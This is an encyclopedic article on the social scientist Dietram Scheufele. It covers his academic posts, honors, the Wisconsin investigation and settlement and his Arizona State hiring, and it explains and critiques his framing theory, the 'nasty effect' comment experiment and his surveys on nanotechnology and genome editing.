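# Dietram Scheufele: career and research in science communication

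## Education, academic posts and departure from Wisconsin

Dietram A. Scheufele is a German-American social scientist who studies how people learn about science and form opinions of it. He taught at Cornell University from 1999 to 2004 and at the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 2004 until August 2026, when he resigned under a settlement that followed an investigation into his conduct. Arizona State University then hired him. In December 2026, its student newspaper reported that Scheufele no longer worked there, citing the university's president, Michael Crow.

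Scheufele studies how scientists, media, policymakers and the public exchange information about science, a field called science communication. Many of his studies deal with emerging technologies, such as nanotechnology and human genome editing, about which most people have little settled opinion. He first became known, though, for theoretical papers on framing, the effect that the presentation of an issue has on how people understand it.

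### Mainz, Madison and Cornell

Scheufele first studied Publizistik, the German discipline of journalism and mass communication, at Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz, with minors in political science and business administration. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Scheufele (2019) dates the degree to 1995 and describes it as equivalent to a B.A. He then earned an M.A. in journalism and mass communication (1997) and a Ph.D. in mass communications (1999) at Wisconsin–Madison, the latter again with a minor in political science.

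Scheufele's early publications reflect his background in political science. His 1999 paper with Jack McLeod and Patricia Moy was about the role of mass media and conversation in local political participation, and his first paper on framing came out the same year. In 2004 he returned to participation with Matthew Nisbet, Dominique Brossard and Erik Nisbet, in a study of people's social settings and the diversity of their acquaintances. Science later became his main focus, and he has tended to treat it as part of political communication, as in his 2014 paper *Science communication as political communication*.

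Cornell hired Scheufele in 1999 as a visiting assistant professor and then as an assistant professor. The American Academy of Political and Social Science's *About Dietram A. Scheufele* starts its list of his posts in 2000, apparently because it leaves out the visiting appointment. Cornell promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2003. Wisconsin hired him as a full professor in 2004, five years after giving him his doctorate, which is quick for an American university.

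In Madison, Scheufele first worked in both the journalism school and the Department of Life Sciences Communication, where he stayed long term. The department belongs to the College of Agricultural and Life Sciences and grew out of a department of agricultural journalism, so its staff had been explaining research to farmers and other lay audiences long before "science communication" became the usual name for the subject. He also served as the department's director of undergraduate studies. He held fellowships or visiting posts at Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Utah and four universities in Germany and Austria (Dresden, Munich, Münster and Vienna).

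### The named chairs and the Morgridge Institute

Scheufele held three named professorships at Wisconsin. Online profiles disagree about his title there, mostly because some pages are old. A named professorship is normally an honor added to an existing job, often with some research money, so one person can hold two at once, as Scheufele did for more than a decade. According to AAPSS, he was John E. Ross Professor in Science Communication from 2009 to 2019 and became Vilas Distinguished Achievement Professor in 2015. In 2019 he exchanged the Ross professorship for the Taylor-Bascom Chair in Science Communication and kept the Vilas professorship.

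He gave up both remaining chairs when he resigned, but AAPSS and an old UW–Madison profile, *Dietram A. Scheufele*, still list them as current. The Morgridge Institute's *Dietram Scheufele* is even older and lists him as the John E. Ross Professor, a title he gave up seven years ago.

The Morgridge Institute for Research is an independent biomedical institute in Madison that works closely with the university. Scheufele's connection with it began when the institute made him an affiliate, along with Brossard, then chair of his department, and Kathryn VandenBosch, the dean of their college. According to UW–Madison's *Research communications experts partner with Morgridge Institute*, the partners planned to measure the outcomes of outreach activities, compare ways of wording a message, and design and test new ways of engaging people on contentious research.

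Scheufele and Brossard later led the institute's Science Communication Incubator Lab. According to the Morgridge Institute's *Developing the science of science communication*, the lab's premise is that scientists are disciplined about their own research but often improvise when they talk to the public, without finding out who the audience is, and then wonder why people misunderstand them.

It is unclear whether Scheufele still has a role at the Morgridge Institute. In June 2026, five months after he had agreed to leave the university, he described himself as an investigator at Morgridge in slides for a symposium of the NOMIS Foundation, a Swiss research funder. His personal website, which he updated after the move to Arizona, does not mention the institute. In a 2026 article on how AI affects biomedical research, the institute refers to the lab's members as Brossard and her colleagues. These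 details are consistent with a role that ended with his Wisconsin job, but they don't confirm that it did.

In the June slides, *Trusted Science in a Polarized, Uncertain World?* (Scheufele, 2026), he also describes his field's "new normal" as consisting of wicked problems, which he defines as "policy dilemmas that science can inform but not solve". The term comes from a 1973 paper by the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. Scheufele names three difficulties for scientists who speak publicly about such problems: facts conflict with people's values, uncertainty is hard to convey, and expertise can gradually become advocacy. On this view, even a perfect explanation of the evidence may not settle a policy question, because the question is only partly about evidence.

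### Honors and work for the National Academies

Scheufele has received honors from his own discipline and from bodies with a much wider membership. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal *Science*, made him a fellow in 2012, an honor it gives for efforts to advance science or its applications. The International Communication Association, the main international society of communication researchers, elected him a fellow in 2016 for his scholarship in the field.

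He is also a member of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which elected him in 2014. Acatech advises German policymakers on technology, so his expertise in how people receive new technologies is useful to it, although he is neither an engineer nor a natural scientist. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elects leading people from every discipline and from public life, elected him in 2022.

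In 2024, AAPSS made him its Harold Lasswell Fellow, a title named after an American political scientist who was a founder of the study of propaganda and mass communication. The same year, Wisconsin–Madison gave him its Hilldale Award for the social sciences, which covers teaching and service as well as research. He had earlier won the university's Chancellor's Distinguished Teaching Award and a teaching prize for young faculty at Cornell.

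Scheufele's work for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine has probably done more to spread his ideas than any of these honors. The academies are private bodies that advise the US government on scientific questions. They are best known for consensus studies, in which a volunteer committee reviews the evidence on a question and agrees on a common text. Scheufele was vice chair of the committee that wrote *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a study of what researchers know about science communication and what they still need to find out. He and a colleague were also the first co-chairs of the academies' standing committee on science communication research and practice.

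From 2012 on he helped organize four of the academies' Sackler Colloquia on the "science of science communication". The phrase expresses the view that researchers should test claims about how to talk to the public as they test other claims. The colloquia brought together social scientists, natural scientists and working communicators, and led to special issues of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where several of his papers appeared. UW–Madison also lists him on three of the academies' advisory bodies, covering the behavioral and social sciences, health policy, and the earth and life sciences. In 2020 the academies made him a lifetime national associate, a status for people with a long record of such unpaid service.

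Outside the academies, Scheufele has co-chaired a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the American Association for the Advancement of Science and sat on the board of trustees of the Klaus Tschira Stiftung, a foundation in Heidelberg, according to his personal website, *Dietram A. Scheufele*. He says he has published more than 300 articles and monographs. He also runs a consultancy, DASEINsight, and has advised the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the AI company DeepMind, among others.

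### The investigation and the settlement

In October 2024, three students complained to Wisconsin–Madison about Scheufele. They alleged sexual harassment, intimidation and hostile behavior, according to The State Press' *ASU hires professor who violated former university's consensual relationship policy*, which draws on university records. Wisconsin–Madison's Office of Compliance completed its investigation in September 2025.

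The investigators found that he had broken the policy on consensual relationships and a faculty rule requiring professional honesty and integrity, but did not find violations of the policies on sexual harassment and hostile behavior, The State Press reported. A university spokesperson described the same two violations in UW–Madison's *Prominent UW-Madison professor agrees to resign after investigation*, a summary of a Wisconsin State Journal article.

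The Cap Times, a Madison newspaper, reported that the investigation found sexual relationships with two students and "unwelcome sexual conduct" with one of them, according to the summary in UW–Madison's *UW-Madison students, records detail investigation of professor*. The two accounts can both be right, since investigators could find that the conduct occurred without finding that it violated the harassment policy.

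The university had scheduled a hearing on the findings for February 2026 under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, but Scheufele and the complainants waived it. A settlement in January 2026 resolved the other allegations without a final disciplinary decision. Scheufele agreed to resign effective August 15, to teach no classes until then, to limit his contact with students and not to seek work at the university again.

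He disputes the findings on both rules. In a statement to the Wisconsin State Journal, he wrote that he had given the university substantial evidence against them and had been ready for live hearings, and that the settlement came "without any admission of wrongdoing by either party".

### Arizona State

Scheufele joined Arizona State's School of Social and Behavioral Sciences the same month as a Foundation Professor, a title the university's president and provost use to honor outstanding faculty. His Arizona State directory entry, *Dietram Scheufele*, places him on the West campus and lists one course for fall 2026, Science, Media and Society.

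The State Press confirmed in early September that Wisconsin had written to Arizona State in July, before Scheufele started there, to report the violation of the consensual relationships policy. An Arizona State spokesperson said the university runs background checks on the people it hires, but could not confirm whether the hiring committee had read the full investigative report. Three months later, the newspaper reported Crow's statement that Scheufele had left.

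## Three papers on framing

Between 1999 and 2016, Scheufele published three papers about what communication researchers should mean by framing. In the earliest, he included almost everything that researchers then called framing. By 2016, he and two colleagues wanted researchers to stop using the word on its own and, preferably, to focus on one narrow effect of how information is presented.

### Sorting the field

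*Framing as a Theory of Media Effects* appeared in the *Journal of Communication* in 1999, the year Scheufele finished his doctorate and moved to Cornell. In it he took up a well-known problem. Six years earlier, the political communication scholar Robert Entman had called framing a "fractured paradigm" because the people who studied it had no common definition or theory. For the sociologist Erving Goffman, frames were the schemes of interpretation people use to make sense of everyday life. Another sociologist, Todd Gitlin, used the word for principles of selection, emphasis and presentation. Druckman (2001) later listed Gitlin's definition alongside several others, including one from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who meant a person's conception of the options and outcomes in a choice. Some of these definitions located the frame in a news story and others in a person's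 mind, so two researchers could both report on "frames" but have measured different things.

Scheufele sorted the existing studies by two questions. Does the researcher look for frames in the media or in individual people? And does the researcher treat the frame as a cause or as an outcome? Together they give four kinds of study, each with its own typical question:

| | Frame as outcome | Frame as cause |
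|---|---|---|
| **Media frames** | What leads journalists to present an issue in a certain way? | How does that presentation affect the audience? |
| **Individual frames** | Where do people's own ways of seeing an issue come from? | How do those ways of seeing it affect their opinions? |

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, later Scheufele's co-author, had already treated media frames as a cause in a 1987 study of television news. People tended to hold individual terrorists responsible when reports dealt with isolated incidents, but more often placed responsibility elsewhere and favored social reform when reports put terrorism in a wider political context.

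Scheufele then joined the four kinds of study into a single process. It starts with frame building, the shaping of how journalists present an issue. Scheufele named five influences on it: social norms, organizational constraints, pressure from interest groups, journalistic routines and journalists' own political views. If a state government proposed a higher tax on businesses, for example, an employers' association might call it a tax on jobs, and a reporter on deadline might borrow the phrase.

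The next stage is frame setting, in which the frame passes from the news to the audience. A reader who had thought of the tax as a way to pay for schools starts to see it as a question about employment. This view then affects the reader's attitudes, behavior or judgments about who is responsible, and the reader may turn against the proposal. Journalists are part of the audience too. A second reporter reads the coverage, comes to think of the proposal as a tax on jobs and writes the next story that way, which starts the process again.

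The model exposed a gap in earlier work, in which experimenters had often compared the story people read with the opinion they gave afterwards, without checking whether the readers had adopted the story's frame in between. The model was a program for research, and Scheufele did not test its links in the paper. It sorted studies by where the frame was and what role it played, and put few limits on what a frame could consist of. Reese, in the prologue to *Framing public life*, remarked that Scheufele had placed framing within a theory of media effects while also allowing frames to be outcomes.

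### Accessibility and applicability

A broad scheme left room for agenda setting, a better-established theory, to absorb framing. Agenda setting holds that news coverage can make an issue prominent in people's minds. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a study of 100 undecided voters in the 1968 US presidential campaign, which found that the issues with the most news coverage were also the ones that voters considered most important. McCombs later treated framing as a branch of agenda setting, which he called "second-level agenda setting", because coverage can also make particular aspects of an issue prominent.

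In *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing Revisited* (2000), Scheufele rejected the merger. His main evidence was an experiment by Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley, which Lecheler and de Vreese's *News Framing Effects* (2019) ranks among the most influential in the field. One group got a local news story that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech, and another got one that presented it as a threat to public order. The free-speech group was more tolerant of the Klan. Nelson and his colleagues also timed people's answers, assuming that a quick answer means an idea comes easily to mind. Ease of recall explained little of the effect. The importance people gave to the various considerations mattered more. Scheufele reasoned that if framing does not work mainly by making ideas easier to recall, it is not just agenda setting on a smaller scale.

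By 2007 he was at Wisconsin and writing with David Tewksbury of the University of Illinois, who had worked out the psychology behind this distinction with Vincent Price ten years earlier. Their paper *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (2007) introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Communication* on how the three effects are related. They defined agenda setting as a strong correlation between how much the media emphasize issues and how important audiences think those issues are. Priming is a change in the standards people use to make political evaluations, and framing is the effect of how an issue is characterized on how people understand it.

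Agenda setting and priming depend on accessibility, meaning how easily an idea comes to mind. Framing depends on applicability, meaning whether people see an idea as relevant to the issue. Scheufele and Tewksbury illustrate framing with a message that links taxes to unemployment.

Suppose the state's main newspaper puts the tax on its front page for a month. Readers who see the headlines every day will tend to name taxes when a pollster asks about the state's most important problems. This effect is called agenda setting, and it depends more on the amount of coverage than on what the stories say. If the pollster then asks how well the governor is doing, priming will tend to make the same readers judge by the governor's record on taxes and give less weight to roads or crime. The framing effect depends on what the stories connect the tax with. If they present it as a question of jobs, readers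 may start to judge the tax by its likely effect on unemployment, which some of them would not otherwise have considered.

The distinction leads to different predictions. Accessibility should fade when other issues push taxes off the front page, but a reader who has accepted that taxes affect jobs will probably keep believing it until something contradicts it. Seeing headlines may be enough for agenda setting, while framing probably requires people to pay attention to the story. Framing should also fail with readers who have no idea of unemployment to apply, unless the story supplies one. Scheufele and Tewksbury admitted that the two mechanisms work together, since people are more likely to use an applicable idea if it comes easily to mind. They presented the point about attention as speculation and said that another study in the same issue gave it only mixed support.

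They also described second-level agenda setting as "not without merit". Scheufele had himself published a study with Sei-Hill Kim and James Shanahan in 2002, in which coverage of a local issue affected which aspects of it people considered important.

The 2007 paper contains two ideas of framing that do not fit together well. Its tax example is about content, because a story that brings up unemployment gives readers different information from a story about school budgets. Yet elsewhere Scheufele and Tewksbury complained that researchers often confuse framing with content. If one group reads about the financial risks of a policy and another about its social consequences, they wrote, the comparison has little to do with the mode of presentation. They found "the very essence of what framing is" in the work of Tversky and Kahneman, who varied the description of a choice and kept its content constant.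 They did not yet ask anyone to stop using the term for differences in content as well.

### The case against the broad term

Nine years later, Scheufele asked that question with Iyengar, by then at Stanford, and Michael Cacciatore of the University of Georgia, who had earned his doctorate at Wisconsin in 2013. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) started from the premise that the word "framing" covers two different things. Equivalence framing, which comes from psychology, presents logically identical information in different ways. Emphasis framing, which comes from sociology, stresses some facts or arguments over others, so the audience gets different content.

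They also held that framing, if it is to be a distinct effect, must be an effect of presentation. Their model case was a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. An unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the respondent has to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 people saw the outcomes as lives saved and another group of 155 saw them as lives lost:

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
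|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The two certain options are equivalent, as are the two gambles, and on average 200 people survive under every option. Most people still avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about lives lost. Because the numbers did not change, Cacciatore and his co-authors could attribute the reversal to the wording.

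The free-speech story about the Klan rally gives people a reason to let the rally go ahead, and the public-order story gives them a reason to worry about it. Readers of the free-speech story may have become more tolerant because free speech is a good argument, which would be ordinary persuasion. The story may instead have made free speech come to mind more easily, which would be an accessibility effect. Or they may have come to see the rally as a free-speech case, which is what Scheufele meant by framing. A difference in tolerance between the two groups fits all three explanations, so it can't show which is right. Cacciatore and colleagues think most experiments on emphasis frames probably have this problem.

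An article about a disarmament treaty should make the treaty more prominent in the mind of almost anyone who reads it. According to Cacciatore and colleagues, however, a framing effect should occur only in people who already have a matching schema, an organized set of ideas that the frame can call up. Counting accessibility effects as framing therefore makes framing look more common and powerful than it is. They saw this as a return to the theories of the 1920s and 1930s, in which media messages had direct and uniform effects on everyone.

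Their last premise is that if "framing" refers to nearly every effect, it explains none of them. Researchers who analyzed news content kept inventing new lists of frames for each issue, with little thought about how these would affect an audience, so their findings did not build on one another. The paper attributes much of this problem to Entman's 1993 definition, which is about selecting some aspects of an issue and making them salient. Entman's article had nearly 1,500 citations in the Web of Science when the paper was written.

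Cacciatore and his co-authors recommended that researchers, at a minimum, say "equivalence framing" or "emphasis framing" instead of just "framing". They also made a recommendation that is much harder to accept, that framing research should concentrate on equivalence and leave out manipulations of emphasis.

The argument for better labels is strong, but the argument for studying only equivalence is weaker because it uses the distinction between accessibility and applicability to support a different one, between emphasis and equivalence. A change in a story's content can still work through applicability, as in the tax example from 2007. Cacciatore and colleagues took their definition of a framing effect from Price, Tewksbury and Elizabeth Powers, and it lists "selection of content" among the features that make an idea applicable. Scheufele had also used the Klan experiment, a clear case of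 emphasis framing, as evidence in 2000 that framing and agenda setting work differently. Response times in that experiment helped to separate the explanations without logically equivalent stories.

The disease problem also may not involve schemas at all. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that felt value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so the certain option is better. For losses, 400 certain deaths weigh √400, or 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs 2√600 ÷ 3, or about 16.3, so the gamble is less bad. This explains why the preference reverses without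 referring to what people already know or believe about diseases.

Cacciatore and colleagues proposed studying the mechanisms further by measuring response times, or by giving people frames that do or don't match the schemas they already hold. They also wanted more work on visual frames, partly because campaigns can now tailor messages to individual voters. Their example was an experiment by Jeremy Bailenson, Iyengar and others, who edited photographs of hypothetical candidates to include some of the viewer's own facial features. Viewers liked these candidates better, although they did not notice the change. This is an odd example of equivalence, because the edited photograph shows a different face and it is hard to say what would make two pictures logically equivalent.

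### Objections

Most published criticism starts from the fact that people who argue about politics rarely offer the public logically equivalent messages. A party that opposes a tax talks about a different subject instead of rewording its rival's figures. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) uses this point to argue for studying emphasis frames, which she considers closer to real political debate. In a 2018 review, she and Christian Burgers found that about nine in ten of the frames political communication researchers had tested in experiments were emphasis frames, so excluding them would leave out most of the field.

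Paul D'Angelo and Donald Shaw were blunter, saying in a passage quoted by Lecheler and de Vreese that the 2016 proposal makes the concept of a frame "largely inapplicable to journalism". Lecheler and de Vreese share the frustration with careless uses of the term, and grant that contrasts as stark as the one between the Klan stories may stretch it. But they consider a definition limited to equivalence too narrow. They prefer to study frames, such as conflict or human interest, that journalists apply to many issues. These frames change the emphasis of a story without giving the audience completely different information, so they fall between the two types.

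Scheufele and his co-authors do not appear to have replied to these critics in print, but he had anticipated the objection. Scheufele and Tewksbury conceded in 2007 that a narrow approach may limit what researchers can learn from experiments about the real world, where a message's effects probably come from both content and framing. They proposed that researchers first isolate each effect and then study how the effects combine. In 2016 Scheufele and his co-authors added that they did not want to stifle framing research and hoped it would find new kinds of equivalence frame. This is a reasonable defense of starting with equivalence experiments, but it gives much less reason to stop studying emphasis, which would have to be part of any later work on how the effects combine.

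Researchers can also study equivalence frames using real problems instead of invented ones like the disease. For instance, a report can describe 100 families losing their homes each day, or 36,500 a year. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman investigated whether people's concern about a real social problem depends on which of two logically equivalent descriptions of its frequency they read. They note that political scientists had done much work on framing but had rarely studied equivalence framing of actual problems and possible solutions.

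Another objection is to the claim that equivalence frames keep information constant. Brugman cites work by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who found that logically equivalent statements can still convey different information. A politician who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy is probably in favor of it, while one who says that a third oppose it may well not be. Listeners who notice this are sensibly responding to information about the speaker. If that happens often, equivalence frames have a milder form of the problem that Scheufele and his co-authors found in emphasis frames, and the two types differ only in degree.

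Some critics object to the focus on individual psychology. In *Power to the frame*, Vliegenthart and van Zoonen (2011) take up an earlier complaint that researchers treat frames simply as features of news content that affect individuals. This criticism applies less to Scheufele's 1999 model than to his later work, because the model starts with the interest groups and newsroom pressures that produce a frame. The 2007 paper still discusses frame building, but the 2016 paper contains little about it. Limiting the definition of framing to equivalent wordings also makes it harder to ask who got people to discuss a tax as a question about jobs.

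McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, would rather keep the variety and organize it, which is close to what Scheufele attempted in 1999. Most of them worked at his university. They sort frames by whether a word, an assertion, an argument or a whole narrative carries them. They also counted experiments on framing effects published between 1994 and 2019, and found that the number grew fastest after 2016.

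## Studies of new technologies with Brossard and Xenos

Scheufele's framing papers were mostly theoretical, but at Wisconsin he also spent many years collecting data, usually with Dominique Brossard and Michael Xenos, on what people think of technologies they know little about. The three argued that people judge a new technology largely by values they already have, so the same information can move two people's opinions further apart.

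### The team and its funding

Brossard studied plant biotechnology in Toulouse before earning a doctorate in communication at Cornell. She also coordinated communication for an agricultural biotechnology project before she began to study public views of such disputed technologies. She later chaired Scheufele's department for 12 years. Xenos worked in another Wisconsin department, Communication Arts, and studied how people use the internet to follow and discuss politics. This expertise was useful to the group because the public got much of its information about new technologies from websites where other readers were arguing.

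The US National Science Foundation paid for much of the early work through two research centers. One was the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State, in which Wisconsin participated from 2006 to 2016. The other was Wisconsin's own Nanoscale Science and Engineering Center, where the communication researchers formed a "Societal Implications" group alongside scientists who worked on materials. Both grants covered whole centers, so their totals don't show how much Scheufele's team received. He and Brossard later also worked from a lab they led at the Morgridge Institute.

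### Values as filters

The group's main target was the deficit model, the view that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it and that more information would win their support. Simis (2016) points out that the model assumes everyone interprets scientific facts in the same way. It is often summarized as "To know science is to love it". Scheufele called the model "thoroughly discredited" in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026).

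By 2011, companies were selling more than 1,300 products that used nanotechnology, the manipulation of materials at very small scales, but most people had no clear idea what it was. Researchers could therefore watch opinions form, which is hard to do with abortion or nuclear power. Many of them expected people who had heard more about nanotechnology to like it more. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, found this expectation throughout the literature, but trust, general views of science and overall worldview mattered more in studies that considered several influences at once.

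Scheufele and his colleagues called such lasting commitments value predispositions. They include religious belief and deference to scientific authority, which is a readiness to leave decisions about science to scientists. Predispositions can affect opinion directly, for instance if religious people are less keen on nanotechnology however much they know about it. The group's more distinctive claim was that values also change how knowledge affects opinion, which is what they meant by a filter.

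In a statistical model, a filter is an interaction between two variables:

support = a + b × knowledge + c × religiosity + d × (knowledge × religiosity)

The effect of one more unit of knowledge is then b + d × religiosity. If religiosity runs from 0 to 1, b is 0.5 and d is −0.4, one more unit of knowledge raises support by 0.5 among the least religious people but by only 0.1 among the most religious. If d were zero, knowledge would have the same effect on everyone, as the deficit model assumes. In 2009, Brossard, Scheufele and two colleagues reported this kind of pattern from a US survey, in which knowledge of nanotechnology was less strongly associated with support for funding it among very religious people.

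In 2015, the three worked with Xuan Liang, Shirley Ho and others to extend the idea beyond the United States. *Value Predispositions as Perceptual Filters* compared survey answers from the United States and Singapore. Singapore is a useful comparison because its government promotes new technology heavily and its population is divided among several large religions. An effect of religiosity that appeared only in American surveys might come from American Christianity or American politics, and have little to do with how people in general use their values. But the two countries differ in too many ways for such a comparison to identify the cause of any difference between them.

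Predispositions can also change the effect of a news story. NC State's *Nuance or Conflict?* describes an experiment in which some people read a news item that presented scientists as disagreeing about nanotechnology and others read one with more nuanced views. Among readers who were highly deferential to scientific authority, those who read the conflict version considered the technology significantly riskier than those who read the nuanced one. Similar readers who saw no quotes from scientists fell about halfway between the two groups. The apparent conflict did not make readers more certain of their opinions.

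### The "nasty effect"

The group's best-known study was also an experiment on nanotechnology, but this time the researchers changed the comments below the article, not the article itself. In *The “Nasty Effect”*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) examined whether incivility affects "lurkers", people who read online discussions without joining in. They defined incivility as "a manner of offensive discussion that impedes the democratic ideal of deliberation". Ashley Anderson, the lead author, had studied at Wisconsin and was then a postdoctoral researcher at George Mason University. Scheufele and Xenos were among the co-authors.

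The team and a science writer wrote a balanced post about nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. All participants read the same post, but half then saw polite comments and the other half saw comments that made the same points with name-calling added. One rude commenter called anyone who failed to see the benefits an idiot. Brossard described the insults as "quite tame" by the standards of the web. The researchers measured how risky readers thought nanotechnology was, and also asked how familiar they were with it, whether they supported it and how religious they were.

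Published accounts give different sample sizes. The university's press release, *Trolls win* (2013), reports a sample of 2,338 Americans, while an op-ed by Brossard and Scheufele, reprinted as *The net effect of mischief makers* (2013), gives 1,183 participants. The larger number may count everyone surveyed, and the smaller one only those who took part in this comparison. The team described the sample as representative of the US population.

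Anderson and her colleagues reported that rude comments polarized readers' views of the risk, according to how religious they were and whether they already supported nanotechnology. Rude comments made opponents see more risk and supporters see less, as *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* summarizes the result. Highly religious readers who saw rude comments were also more likely than less religious ones to consider nanotechnology risky. A blog post, Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations*, repeats some figures from *The Chronicle of Higher Education* for people who were already wary of the technology:

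| Comments below the article | Saw low risk | Saw high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 43% | 46% |
| Rude | 32% | 52% |

Among these readers, the share who saw a high risk rose by six points and the share who saw a low risk fell by 11, so the share who gave neither answer also rose. These figures cover only wary readers, so they don't measure how rude comments affect readers in general.

Popular accounts often missed the polarization result, and statements from Wisconsin contributed to the misunderstanding. In January 2013, the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced that the less civil the comments were, the more risk readers saw, which is a claim about the average reader. Brossard said something similar in an NPR interview, published as WFDD's *Nasty Effect*, when she described people who saw the rude comments as having become "more against the technology". Polarization can occur without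 any change in the average. If rude comments raised perceived risk by half a point among opponents and lowered it by half a point among an equal number of supporters, the average would stay the same even though every reader had changed. An editor who believed the simpler version would expect rude comments to turn readers against whatever an article described, but in the published result they could also make its supporters less worried.

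The researchers assigned the comments at random, so they could attribute a difference between the two groups to the name-calling. But they could not assign religiosity or support. Religious readers also differ from others in age, education and politics, any of which might explain why they reacted differently to the insults.

The study comes close to the equivalence framing that Scheufele would later defend, although an insult also tells readers how strongly other people feel.

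### What editors did with it

In September 2013, *Popular Science* closed the comments on most of its website. Scheufele's department announced that its research had informed the decision (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *LSC research informs website decision on comments*, 2013). Suzanne LaBarre, the magazine's online content director, began her own announcement with "Comments can be bad for science" (quoted in Knight Science Journalism's *LaBarre Manifesto*). She complained of trolls and spambots, but she worried more that commenters were undermining established science beneath the magazine's own stories (LaBarre, *Why We’re Shutting Off Our Comments*, 2013). She planned to keep comments open on selected articles and pointed readers to social media and email for the rest.

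The experiment gives limited support for closing comments because it compared rude comments with polite ones, rather than with no comments at all. Brossard did not recommend closing them. She told NPR that online conversation was important, that she did not want heavy editing, and that each news organization had to set its own limits. She also knew how hard moderation could be. Her op-ed with Scheufele in *The New York Times* received 400 comments in two hours, and the newspaper then stopped accepting more.

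Marie-Claire Shanahan, who studies science education, thought the studies behind the magazine's decision were not that solid (National Association of Science Writers, 2013). According to the Scientific American post, the nanosilver article's author never appeared in the comments. The experiment therefore did not test whether a writer who answers questions and responds to rude commenters might change how others read the discussion.

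Later studies support parts of the finding. In 2020, a research report from the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the 'nasty effect' exist?"), repeated the experiment with 162 people and added nuclear power as a second technology. Rude comments had no detectable effect on views of nanotechnology, but they did affect views of nuclear power, depending on what readers had thought of it beforehand. The nanotechnology result is weak evidence against the original study because the sample was so small. An even split would leave about 81 people for each technology, and estimates from 81 people are almost four times less precise than estimates from 1,183. The Wisconsin team had chosen nanotechnology partly because people knew so little about it, so the nuclear power result may mean that rude comments strengthen an opinion only if it is already firm.

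Most of the original team later studied how incivility affects people's view of the media, in *Toxic Talk* (2018). Other researchers have used "nasty effect" for any harm that rude comments do to the people or articles they attack, which is a different claim from polarization. In one experiment with 1,246 German internet users, people who saw harassing comments below scientists' posts trusted those scientists slightly less than people who saw no comments (3.39 against 3.65 on a five-point scale). Their trust in scientists in general and their acceptance of a claim made by one of the scientists did not change. There is decent evidence that insults can damage their target, but researchers have done less to test the original finding that rude comments push opponents and supporters of a technology in opposite directions.

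### Human genome editing

By 2015 Scheufele was also describing human germline editing, which changes the genome in ways that children can inherit, as politicized science. He listed it as an example in a talk published as Scheufele (2018), in *(New) political interfaces in the life sciences*.

In 2017, Scheufele, Xenos, Brossard and three colleagues published a survey of 1,600 American adults on human genome editing in *Science*. They asked about edits to treat disease and edits to enhance healthy people, and distinguished somatic edits from germline edits, which children can inherit. About two-thirds of respondents found treatment acceptable whether or not the change was heritable, although much of the expert debate had been about heritability. About four in ten accepted somatic enhancement, and about a quarter accepted germline enhancement.

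McCaughey and colleagues had earlier surveyed a very different group, 12,562 social media users in 185 countries, according to *Predicting Public Attitudes Toward Gene Editing of Germlines*. About 63% supported editing embryos to prevent a life-threatening disease, and 59% supported editing children or adults to cure one. The respondents were mostly young men, so the percentages are a poor estimate of world opinion. But both surveys found that many people accept heritable edits for medical purposes.

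In the 2017 survey, about half of the most religious respondents supported genome editing for treatment, compared with about three-quarters of the least religious. Support varied more with knowledge, from about a third of respondents who knew little about genome editing to about three-quarters of those who knew a lot.

Much of the knowledge gap in support for treatment was between people who had an opinion and people who had none, because about half of those with little knowledge neither supported nor opposed it. On enhancement, the most knowledgeable respondents divided about evenly between support and opposition. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for the deficit model than it first appears. More knowledgeable people seem more likely to have a definite view, and that view is favorable when the purpose is medical. Very religious people and very knowledgeable people did agree that scientists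 should consult the public before using the technology.

More recent work supports the emphasis on religion. In *Religious factors predict support for genomic medicine more strongly than politics*, DuBois, Chin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,939 American adults from nine religious groups, counting atheists and agnostics as one group. Religious factors predicted support for genomic medicine better than politics, education or trust did.

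### Science as politics

In *Science communication as political communication* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2014), Scheufele generalized from this kind of research, arguing that debates about new science are partly political, moral and legal, much like the wicked problems in his 2026 slides. A geneticist can estimate how often an edit will go wrong, but has no special authority on whether parents should be free to choose a taller child. The geneticist also competes for public attention with churches, companies, patient groups and politicians, some of which have had much more practice at getting it. Scheufele wanted science communicators to learn from research on public opinion and political communication so that people would still hear scientists in such debates.

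Scheufele gave an example in his 2015 talk. When J. Craig Venter put synthetic DNA into a living bacterial cell in 2010, some people called it "creating life in the lab" and others "jump-starting life". The first phrase invites a religious objection that the second mostly avoids, and neither adds much to a reader's knowledge of biology.

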